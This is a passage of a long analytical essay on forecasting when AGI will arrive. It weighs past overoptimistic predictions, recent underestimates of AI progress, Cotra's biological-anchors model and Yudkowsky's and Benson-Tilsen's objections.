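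For AI, the answer depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class. The students took 1.64 times as long as they expected. Stretching the invented forecast by the same factor moves its median from the end of 2031 to early 2035 and lowers the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 from 30% to 18%. Simon's chess prediction took four times as long to come true as he expected, and a stretch that large moves the median to 2046. There's no obvious way to decide whether building AGI is more like writing a thesis or like computer chess in 1957.

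When Buehler and colleagues asked people to predict when somebody else would finish a task, people gave dates that were too late, not too early. So the planning fallacy is a good reason to discount an AI company head's forecast about the company's own plans, but a poor reason to discount the same date from an outsider. Even the students' forecasts were very informative. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, so the students who expected to take longer generally did. An optimistic forecast may therefore need to be moved later, but ignoring it would be a mistake.

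### Driverless cars and radiologists

Driverless cars are the best modern example of hidden difficulty. In 1995 a van from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a trip across the United States, while researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would have access to driverless cars within five years. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public eight years later, in part of the Phoenix area. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the next year, but in 2026 all the world's driverless taxis together still number far fewer than a million.

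In 2026 Waymo carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, and its cars have far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. The capability exists, but only within limits. A competent driver can rent a car in an unfamiliar country and take it over a snowy mountain pass, which no driverless service offers. Deployment is further behind, because a company needs permits, depots and many expensive cars before it can serve a city. Engineers spent much of the 25 years between the Carnegie Mellon van and the first public service on the rare situations that make up the last 2%, so slow deployment doesn't explain that gap.

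Radiology is weaker evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. He was roughly right about the capability on some kinds of scan. In the MASAI trial, which involved more than 100,000 women in Sweden, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than ordinary screening and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial covered only breast screening, so it doesn't show that AI beats radiologists on every kind of scan.

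Hinton's advice about training was bad. American hospitals offered a record number of training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and in 2026 radiology is still a human profession that uses a lot of AI. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

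Most of Hinton's error was therefore about employment, which has little to do with when AGI will arrive. Part of it is still relevant, because Hinton overlooked plenty of radiologists' cognitive work, all of which an AGI would have to do. The lesson from driving applies more directly wherever mistakes have very serious consequences. It matters less in work like mathematics, where a machine can discard a hundred failed attempts and present only the proof that succeeded.

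### What the early forecasts rested on

The pioneers did not extrapolate from measurements. Simon based his predictions on a handful of programs and an impression that research was moving fast, and he warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". Good introduced his date of 1978 with "for what it is worth". Today's forecasters can use measured trends in computing power, spending and test scores, but they still have to judge how far those trends must continue before AI becomes general.

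The shortage of computing power would have been a useful warning against early dates in the 1960s. Minsky said in 1961 that an IBM 704 with more memory might possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, although he doubted it. The 704 did about 12,000 calculations a second. If a brain does 10^15, the figure Erdil uses, the machine was too slow by a factor of about 80 billion. Closing that gap takes a little over 36 doublings, or 73 years at one doubling every two years, which gives 2034. The match with today's forecasts is partly luck, because an estimate of the brain's speed a thousand times higher or lower would move the date by 20 years. But even the earliest of those dates is decades later than Simon and Good predicted.

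Some forecasters did reason like this. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that a brain does about ten trillion calculations a second. He expected supercomputers to match it by 2010 and cheap personal computers to do so by 2030. Supercomputers got there soon after 2000, so he was, if anything, too cautious about hardware. But in 2010 they were still far less intelligent than people, so anybody who took his first date as a forecast of AGI was too optimistic. Even with enough computing power to run a mind, engineers lacked the program and the much greater computing power needed to train one. Later models, including one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, estimate the computing power needed for training.

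Kurzweil also relied on trends in computing. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. His date hasn't passed yet, and it looks much less outlandish than when he first gave it.

In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which uses a cleaned-up version of Armstrong and Sotala's data, the median date among people who made predictions before 2000 was 1988 for AI researchers and 2031 for futurists, a group that includes several people who extrapolated from computing power. The comparison is rough because it covers only seven researchers and eight futurists, and it exaggerates the difference in method because the researchers mostly made their predictions earlier. Still, forecasts based on computing power seem to have a different record from those based on enthusiasm. They have tended to be early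 about what the hardware would be able to do, but nobody has shown that they miss by a factor of four.

### Whether failure predicts failure

The record also contains fewer independent failures than "seventy years" suggests. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The collection behind Armstrong and Sotala's study has only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two of them by Moravec, and all three extrapolated from computing power. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems, so its collapse is weak evidence about forecasts of AGI. Most of the famous failures come from a few people in the 1950s and 1960s who knew each other and shared ideas, so they are closer to one mistake than to a dozen.

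Some of their contemporaries avoided the mistake by looking at the methods, at a time when there was hardly any record of failed forecasts to rely on. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another Dartmouth organiser, said in 1961 that tasks like recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer, in which no single part has a simple job of its own. This is a fair description of a modern neural network. Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in detail in 1965, and Muehlhauser judges that he was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

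We should also expect a long run of failed predictions whether AGI is near or far. Simon's forecast for 1980 was equally wrong whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2080. Anyone who had applied the inductive argument to computer chess would have been right every year from 1967 to 1996 and wrong in 1997, with nothing in the argument to indicate that 1997 would be different.

The failed predictions are evidence of how much to trust experts' intuitions. Suppose other evidence suggests a 10% chance of AGI within five years, and then the head of a laboratory predicts it. If such people are four times as likely to make that prediction when it is true, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%. If the historical record shows that they would make it just as often either way, the chance stays at 10%. It would fall below 10% only if experts predicted AGI more often when it wasn't coming. A poor record can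 therefore justify ignoring an expert's opinion, but not discounting evidence that doesn't depend on that opinion, such as what AI can now do.

Past predictions that came too early therefore support a large discount on short timelines based mainly on what people who build AI say, but a much smaller one on timelines extrapolated from measurements, which may already allow for delays. A sceptic who cites the record of AI forecasts also has to count all of it, including the forecasts made since 2020, many of which expected slower progress than occurred.

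## Recent predictions that came too late

Recent underestimates of AI progress could be a reason to move today's forecasts earlier, if old overestimates are a reason to move them later. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of progress with what people had forecast. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had done better but still expected too little. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

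### Eighteen months of forecasts

Many of these forecasts come from the panel whose experts gave 2050 as their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The Forecasting Research Institute also puts its questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so he was scoring himself as well as others.

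FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd expected AI to score 32% on it by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, a more optimistic forecast than most of the panel's. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue (the current rate of revenue scaled up to a full year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It had already reached $100 billion by July.

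The panel also forecast AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the evaluation group METR measured a new Anthropic model at 3.1 hours on May 8, three days before the survey closed.

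Todd blames his own inaccurate forecasts on two mistakes. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated gains at low scores. If progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. He says his forecasts became more accurate once he corrected both mistakes.

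The record looks more one-sided than it is because Todd published his scoring in October, when many of the forecasts were for the end of December. AI can beat such a forecast at any time, but it can't be said to have fallen short until the year is over. For example, Todd admits that his forecast of $225 billion in annualized revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high, but he couldn't yet count it as a miss. The timing can't explain the FrontierMath result, though, because the score was nearly three times his forecast with three months to go.

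### The surprise in mathematics

Forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics well before the period Todd assessed. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of problems from school competitions. The best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025, but a Google model scored 50% in June 2022.

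In a larger tournament in 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had on average given a 9.7% probability to the AI results that occurred, and experts 24.6%.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
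|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results weren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores together, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen.

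The biggest error was about unsolved problems in mathematics. In Katja Grace's December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major one, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. Between August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to 277 experts for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

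In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The researchers in Grace's survey had expected the first Millennium problem to take about 30 years, but it took less than two. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted this kind of progress, and Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

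Long-range forecasts like the one for 2054 are a biased sample, because only those that were too late can have been proven wrong by now. If the same researchers were too optimistic about something they expected in 2040, nobody will find out for years. Forecasts for a date that has already passed don't have this problem, because they could have missed in either direction. The MATH forecast for June 2022 was one of these, and it was far too low.

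It's also unclear how much earlier forecasters should now expect AGI. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, seven years before the date they later gave for a Millennium problem. If they had been right about the order, AGI would already be here. So part of their mistake was overestimating how general an intelligence had to be to solve such a problem, as early researchers did with chess. A forecaster would make the same mistake by moving AGI 28 years earlier because the mathematics came 28 years earlier.

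### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027* is the most useful recent example of optimism because it contains so many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with what had happened by early 2026 and estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised the estimate to about 75%, using data up to July.

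Some individual predictions were far off. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months late, and AI sped up AI research less than expected. But OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

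In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the overall pace at 70 to 90%. The update dropped some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, which may explain some of the improvement. The dropped prediction about SWE-bench Verified had been among the scenario's clearest overestimates.

Slower progress than in *AI 2027* doesn't show that its authors' actual forecasts were too early. Scott Alexander, one of the authors, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the scenario be thought of as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Anyone who used it as a central forecast would need to make a modest correction for the slower pace. If every wait in the invented forecast were a third longer, its median would move from the end of 2031 to about September 2033, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 would fall from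 30% to 22.5%.

Company leaders' predictions have been further off. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three of their predictions that did not come true in 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human. The website selects the most prominent predictions and had graded only five by September 2026, so its figures are weak evidence of how often company leaders are right.

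Todd assumes that anything company leaders expect in six months will take between six and 18. He calls their forecasts only a little too optimistic, but by his rule things could take three times as long as they predict. AGI that they expect in three years could take nine if their errors grow in proportion to the wait, but no more than four if they tend to be up to a year late however distant the event. Eighteen months of forecasts aren't enough to tell which is right.

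Some independent researchers also thought very fast progress was possible. Early in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw reasonably compelling arguments that AI might soon complete eight-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate. In August, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that this hadn't happened, and that progress that year had been about 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

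### Test scores and real-world use

People may underestimate progress on tasks with clear scores and overestimate how quickly anyone will use a technology. This would explain why AI succeeded at mathematics earlier than predicted, while driverless cars arrived later. It would also fit the 2022 tournament, where the forecasters who underestimated AI's scores were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 320,000 tonnes that year and experts expected 600,000, but they removed about 10,000.

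A superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expects driverless taxis to spread slowly even if the cars drive well, because companies have to deal with new regulations in each city.

A good test of the explanation is to ask the same people to forecast both test scores and real-world effects. A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked for forecasts of both for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of the survey's 421 respondents with the results.

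| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
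| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted test scores fairly accurately but greatly underestimated revenue, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. They overestimated only SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern. They also did far better than Todd on FrontierMath, forecasting a higher score than he did for a date a year sooner, even though they made their forecast months earlier. Most of them followed the AI Digest, and half of them expected human-level machines by 2030. The claim that almost everyone underestimated AI therefore depends partly on which forecasters are counted.

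Other measures of use have also exceeded forecasts. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August.

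People don't always overestimate how much AI will be used. AI seems to spread quickly when customers can use it on computers they already own, and slowly when a company has to build something or get permission first. Revenue from AI can also grow quickly while it mostly assists people and rarely replaces them. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. But slow adoption is evidence against early AGI only if it happens because AI can't yet do the work.

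### How fast and how far

The old and recent predictions were about different things. Simon and Minsky were predicting when machines would have very broad abilities, so they needed to know how much work was left. Recent forecasters have mostly predicted how far AI would move along an existing scale in the next year or two. People can underestimate both how fast AI is improving and how far it has to go. If a forecaster thinks AGI needs ten units of work at one unit a year, and both numbers are really twice as large, AGI still takes ten years.

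People who predict the next year well don't necessarily have better views about AGI. In the AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected them later. This makes sense, because someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are weak evidence about AGI. Erdil's forecast of about 20 years relies partly on this view. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions showed no correlation with views about the risk of human extinction or other existential catastrophes, although that is a different question from when AGI will arrive.

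In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) is more impressed by the recent record. He doubts that superintelligence will arrive soon and quickly transform the world, but thinks the record on AI's capabilities seems to favour people who expect this over many of their critics. Besides the Olympiad result, he cites a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well. That is some evidence, but people also remember the scenario because it held up, and have forgotten many others. Williams argues that the best objections now concern how fast and how far AI will go, not the direction.

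Eighteen months is too short to settle even how fast AI is progressing. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous one. By April 2026 it was moving its forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo forecasts when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI. He moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August he had moved it to November 2027.

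The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research changed even more. In February it was one of the main measures on which reality lagged behind *AI 2027*. In November Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large an effect by then below 4%.

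Lifland's forecasts show how hard it is to tell whether a discount has improved a forecast. When *AI 2027* came out, his model gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder. He moved his own median to 2030 to allow for difficulties the model might have left out. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* records that in August 2026 he was glad he had done so. By November he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. If they are right, his discount moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

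The record since 2021 is better evidence than any 18-month period. Forecasters underestimated AI's mathematical ability in 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025, despite several chances to learn from their errors. But all these errors come from one period, when spending on AI grew very quickly and language models kept improving in response. They are good evidence that forecasters have been slow to believe in this trend, but weaker evidence about what will happen if spending growth slows.

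For a short timeline based on measured trends, the recent record is the better guide to how fast AI is improving, and it gives no reason to think such forecasts generally exaggerate the speed. The older record is more useful for judging how much work remains, because nobody has measured that and the pioneers badly underestimated it. A discount should therefore apply to the forecaster's estimate of the remaining work, and it should be smaller if that estimate already includes a wide margin.

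The recent errors are also a reason to move some old forecasts earlier. The researchers who gave medians of 2047 and 2116 answered in October 2023, before almost all the results in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave its median of 2050 in spring 2026, before AI solved a Millennium problem, and its members seem to change their minds slowly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose only 0.2 points on a scale that runs up to ten. The AI Futures Project's November forecast already reflects the faster progress of 2026, so moving it earlier for that reason would count the same evidence twice.

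## What follows when the difficulty is unknown

Nobody has measured how much work remains before AGI. That uncertainty alone doesn't justify confidence that AGI is far off, though people often take it as a reason to expect AGI later. A forecaster who expects AGI in about a century is also making a confident claim about the next few years. If the chance is the same every year, a median of 100 years leaves only a 3.4% chance that AGI arrives within five, so the forecaster has to be nearly 97% sure that it won't. That level of confidence may be correct, but it requires evidence that AGI is hard.

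### Humility cuts both ways

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) includes an invented critic, Humbali, who thinks that humility always favours later dates. Humbali points out that Yudkowsky puts more probability into each year before 2050 than other forecasters do. He argues that if Yudkowsky allowed for being wrong, Yudkowsky would spread the probability more thinly and his median would move later. Yudkowsky replies with a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. By Humbali's standard, this forecast should be extremely humble because it spreads probability so thinly. But it implies only about a 1% chance of AGI in the next thousand years, which Humbali has to admit is overconfident.

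There is no neutral way to spread probability over future dates. Suppose three people claim to know nothing about when AGI will come. Ann spreads the probability evenly over the next ten years, which gives a 50% chance within five. Ben spreads it evenly over the next century and gets 5%. Carla spreads it evenly over orders of magnitude, so that one to ten years is as likely as ten to 100 or 100 to 1,000, and gets 23%. They would need to know something about AI to decide among these numbers.

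Admitting more uncertainty can still lower the probability a forecaster gives to AGI arriving soon, if they were very confident that it would. Widening a forecast around the same median moves the chance of AGI by any given date toward 50%. If the AI Futures Project's members decided they knew less than they thought, a forecast at the top of their 35 to 65% range should fall, and one at the bottom should rise.

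Yudkowsky has noticed that events tend to take longer than he guesses, so he moves his own dates slightly later. This discount is legitimate because it corrects errors that were consistently in one direction. A forecaster whose predicted dates were too late, as Todd's recently were, would have to move them earlier for the same reason.

People make a similar mistake when they find uncertainty reassuring. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander describes the "safe uncertainty fallacy" as arguing that nobody has any idea what will happen, so everything will be fine. Alexander was mainly criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI and that society should go ahead with it. But he says people had reasoned this way about timelines for years, saying nobody could know when AGI would come and then behaving as if it must be far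 away.

Alexander also suggests giving a 50% chance to any statement you are totally uncertain about. That doesn't work for dates, because the chances of AGI arriving in 2027, 2028 and 2029 can't each be 50%. His better suggestion, for cases where proof is impossible, is to make a best guess from whatever evidence there is.

### Estimating the difficulty in computing power

In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra made a very detailed guess of this kind about when AI might change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary of her model, she narrowed this to the question of when a developer will be able to afford enough computation to train a model that could have such an effect.

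Cotra began by estimating how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms. The human brain is the only example of general intelligence, so she asked how much computation had gone into producing it. She counted this in several very different ways, which she called biological anchors.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median estimate of operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Everything one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
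| Neural network | Training a network that computes about as much per second as a brain | 10^32, 3 × 10^34 or 10^37 | 65% |
| Genome | Training a similar system with only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | Everything that animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all of these are much too low.

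The neural-network anchor has three estimates because nobody knows how long a model must work before it is clear whether a change to it has helped. If about 17 minutes or less is enough, training takes relatively little compute. If it takes up to 12 days, training needs a few hundred times as much compute, and if it takes months or years, the requirement rises by a similar factor again. Cotra considered this the largest source of uncertainty in her forecasting model.

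Cotra next estimated what developers could afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025. She capped the total fall in price at about a factor of a million, and spending on one training run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

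For each year, Cotra then compared the computation that training might require with the computation developers could afford. If they could afford 10^33 operations in a given year, the chance that they could train the model by then was the share of her estimates below 10^33. This gave a chance of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. She thought the early figures were too high, because obstacles such as regulation might cause delays, and the late ones too low, because researchers would have had time to find other methods.

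Cotra handled unknown difficulty well by acknowledging that she didn't know how much computation AGI needs and giving estimates that covered 13 orders of magnitude. But she was much less careful in estimating how fast developers would reach those amounts.

### How the forecast went wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander finds that much of the model held up. AI has improved mainly because developers used more computation, as Cotra expected, and spending and chip prices have roughly followed her assumptions. But he no longer finds a median in the 2050s plausible. He relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. Crox put the factor at 10.7, close to the 11.25 that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

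Alexander estimates that the model had to cover twelve orders of magnitude. With growth of 3.6 times a year, that takes about 22 years, or until 2042 if the count starts in 2020. With growth of 10.7 times a year, it takes about 12 years, or until 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth to slow after 2025. Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version of the model and got 2030.

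Most of the error came from algorithms, which Cotra and Davidson expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. They actually became about three times as efficient each year. Correcting only this number raises the growth of effective compute to about 8.3 times a year and cuts the 22 years to 13.

Cotra based her estimate mainly on a study of image recognition. By 2019, matching AlexNet, the best network of 2012, took 44 times less computation, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for AGI, with a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark but not at AGI, and that AGI might require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement.

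This was a discount for complexity, and it made the forecast worse. If Cotra had used the study's rate unchanged, twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years instead of 22. But relying on the study was a bigger problem than the discount. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task, and it is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the simple improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, while developers of the most advanced models work on hard ones.

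Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn later criticized her for using single numbers instead of ranges for rates like this one. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had thought that effective compute was equally likely to grow 2, 3.6 or 10.7 times a year. Twelve orders of magnitude would then take about 40, 22 or 12 years. The median is still 22 years, but there is a one-in-three chance of 12. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's typical forecast, so a wider range of dates was needed more than a discount on short timelines.

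The measurements show only how fast effective compute has grown. Nobody will know whether twelve orders of magnitude is the right distance until somebody builds AGI. The corrected model agrees with many current forecasts, but this is only weak confirmation because some of those forecasters extrapolate from the same trends.

### What a thousandfold mistake costs

Suppose hidden difficulties mean AGI needs a thousand times as much effective compute as a forecaster thinks. At the growth rate that Cotra and Davidson assumed, AGI would arrive 5.4 years later than forecast. At the measured rate, it would arrive only 2.9 years later. While effective compute grows this fast, even a huge mistake about difficulty changes the date only modestly, which is one of the best replies to the argument from complexity.

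The growth may not last. Cotra limits spending on a training run to 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which is now roughly $300 billion. If the largest run costs $3 billion today and that figure multiplies by 2.5 each year, spending reaches the limit in five years. Chips and algorithms would keep improving, but algorithms might improve more slowly, since researchers need ever larger experiments to test them.

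The table shows what would happen if effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 each year from 2020 to 2030 and doubled each year after that. The slowdown is hypothetical, and its date and size are guesses.

| Effective compute needed, relative to 2020 | Growth continues | Growth slows in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve orders of magnitude | 2032 | 2036 |
| Fifteen orders of magnitude | 2035 | 2046 |

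Underestimating the difficulty by a factor of a thousand delays AGI by about three years if growth continues, but by about ten if it slows. Hidden difficulty and slower growth together therefore delay AGI much more than either does alone. A forecaster who takes both seriously should give each year before the slowdown a relatively high chance of AGI and each year after it a much lower one. If AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s and growth has slowed, it could easily take another decade or more.

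A sceptic who says only that AGI is harder than it looks has a fairly weak case against a forecast based on effective compute. The case is much stronger if the sceptic can also show that growth in effective compute will slow before developers reach AGI.

### When computing power is the wrong measure

All this arithmetic assumes that more effective compute can make up for whatever AI lacks. Yudkowsky doesn't think anybody knows this. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that the date of AGI depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much hardware they would need given what they know. The first is easy to plot, but nobody knows how to plot the other two. The brain offers little help, because engineers' designs will use computation differently from evolution's. Yudkowsky points out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody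 would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

Yudkowsky tests Cotra's approach on the recent past. If progress in algorithms halves the computation needed every two or three years, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with only eight to 16 times the computing power that DeepMind's AlphaGo used a decade later. He finds this very hard to believe. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers, so a bigger computer would have helped them very little. In 2007 the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the answers of 107 separate models. The team had no standard way to use that much extra computation to make one better model.

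When an idea like that is missing, it makes no sense to convert a thousandfold error into 2.9 years, because developers could increase computing power a thousandfold and still not have AGI. Yudkowsky imagines Moravec using the same conversion in 1988 to defend his forecast that AGI would arrive in 2010. This imaginary Moravec says that even if he is wrong by three orders of magnitude, Moore's law would make up the difference in ten years, but AGI didn't arrive by 2020 either.

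The objection alone is no reason to expect AGI earlier or later. Yudkowsky has an imaginary member of Open Philanthropy ask how he can call Cotra's estimate irrelevant and also say that its date is too late. He admits that the question is fair. He thinks the estimate is very weak evidence about when AGI will come, and he has other reasons to expect it before 2050.

His main reason is that researchers look for methods that need less computing power instead of waiting for hardware to catch up with a demanding one. Because knowledge usually accumulates, the amount of hardware they need tends to fall. If the known route to AGI would take until the 2050s, he thinks somebody will probably find a shorter one first. Yudkowsky avoids naming a year, but according to Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors*, he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

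The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also thinks that ideas are missing, but he expects AGI much later and has put the chance of it arriving by 2045 at around 20%. In his view, today's systems don't form and revise concepts as people do, and the lack of a known obstacle isn't a reason to expect that larger versions will learn to. Many more people work on AI than before, but he thinks most of them extend existing methods, so the supply of basic ideas has grown much more slowly than spending.

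Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen disagree mostly about how quickly researchers find new ideas, and neither has a good way to measure this. The record since 2021 is mixed. Yudkowsky suspected that models built like GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Models have gone well beyond that, but developers also changed their methods, most importantly by training models to do much more computation before they answer. Alexander thinks this change was too small to be the kind of new approach Yudkowsky had in mind. If he is right, AI has improved very quickly since 2020 without such an approach.

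Benson-Tilsen has said he would change his mind if AI produced new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often. The mathematical results of 2026 should shift his view somewhat, since AI solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. But they may not fully persuade him, because a proof can be new without containing an important new concept.

A forecaster who doesn't know whether more effective compute is enough for AGI can give some weight to each possibility. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it is enough, and that the chance of AGI within ten years is 70% if so and 20% if an idea is missing. The overall chance is then 50%. For a forecaster who had previously considered only compute, the drop from 70% to 50% is a substantial but reasonable discount. It would be smaller for someone who shares Yudkowsky's view that new ideas are just as likely to speed things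 up.

### Learning from seventy years of failure

If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had, nobody can extrapolate toward it. But people have been trying to build AGI since 1956, and their failure so far is some evidence that it is difficult. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated how strong that evidence is. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and whether anyone had built AGI. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, and at no greater cost.

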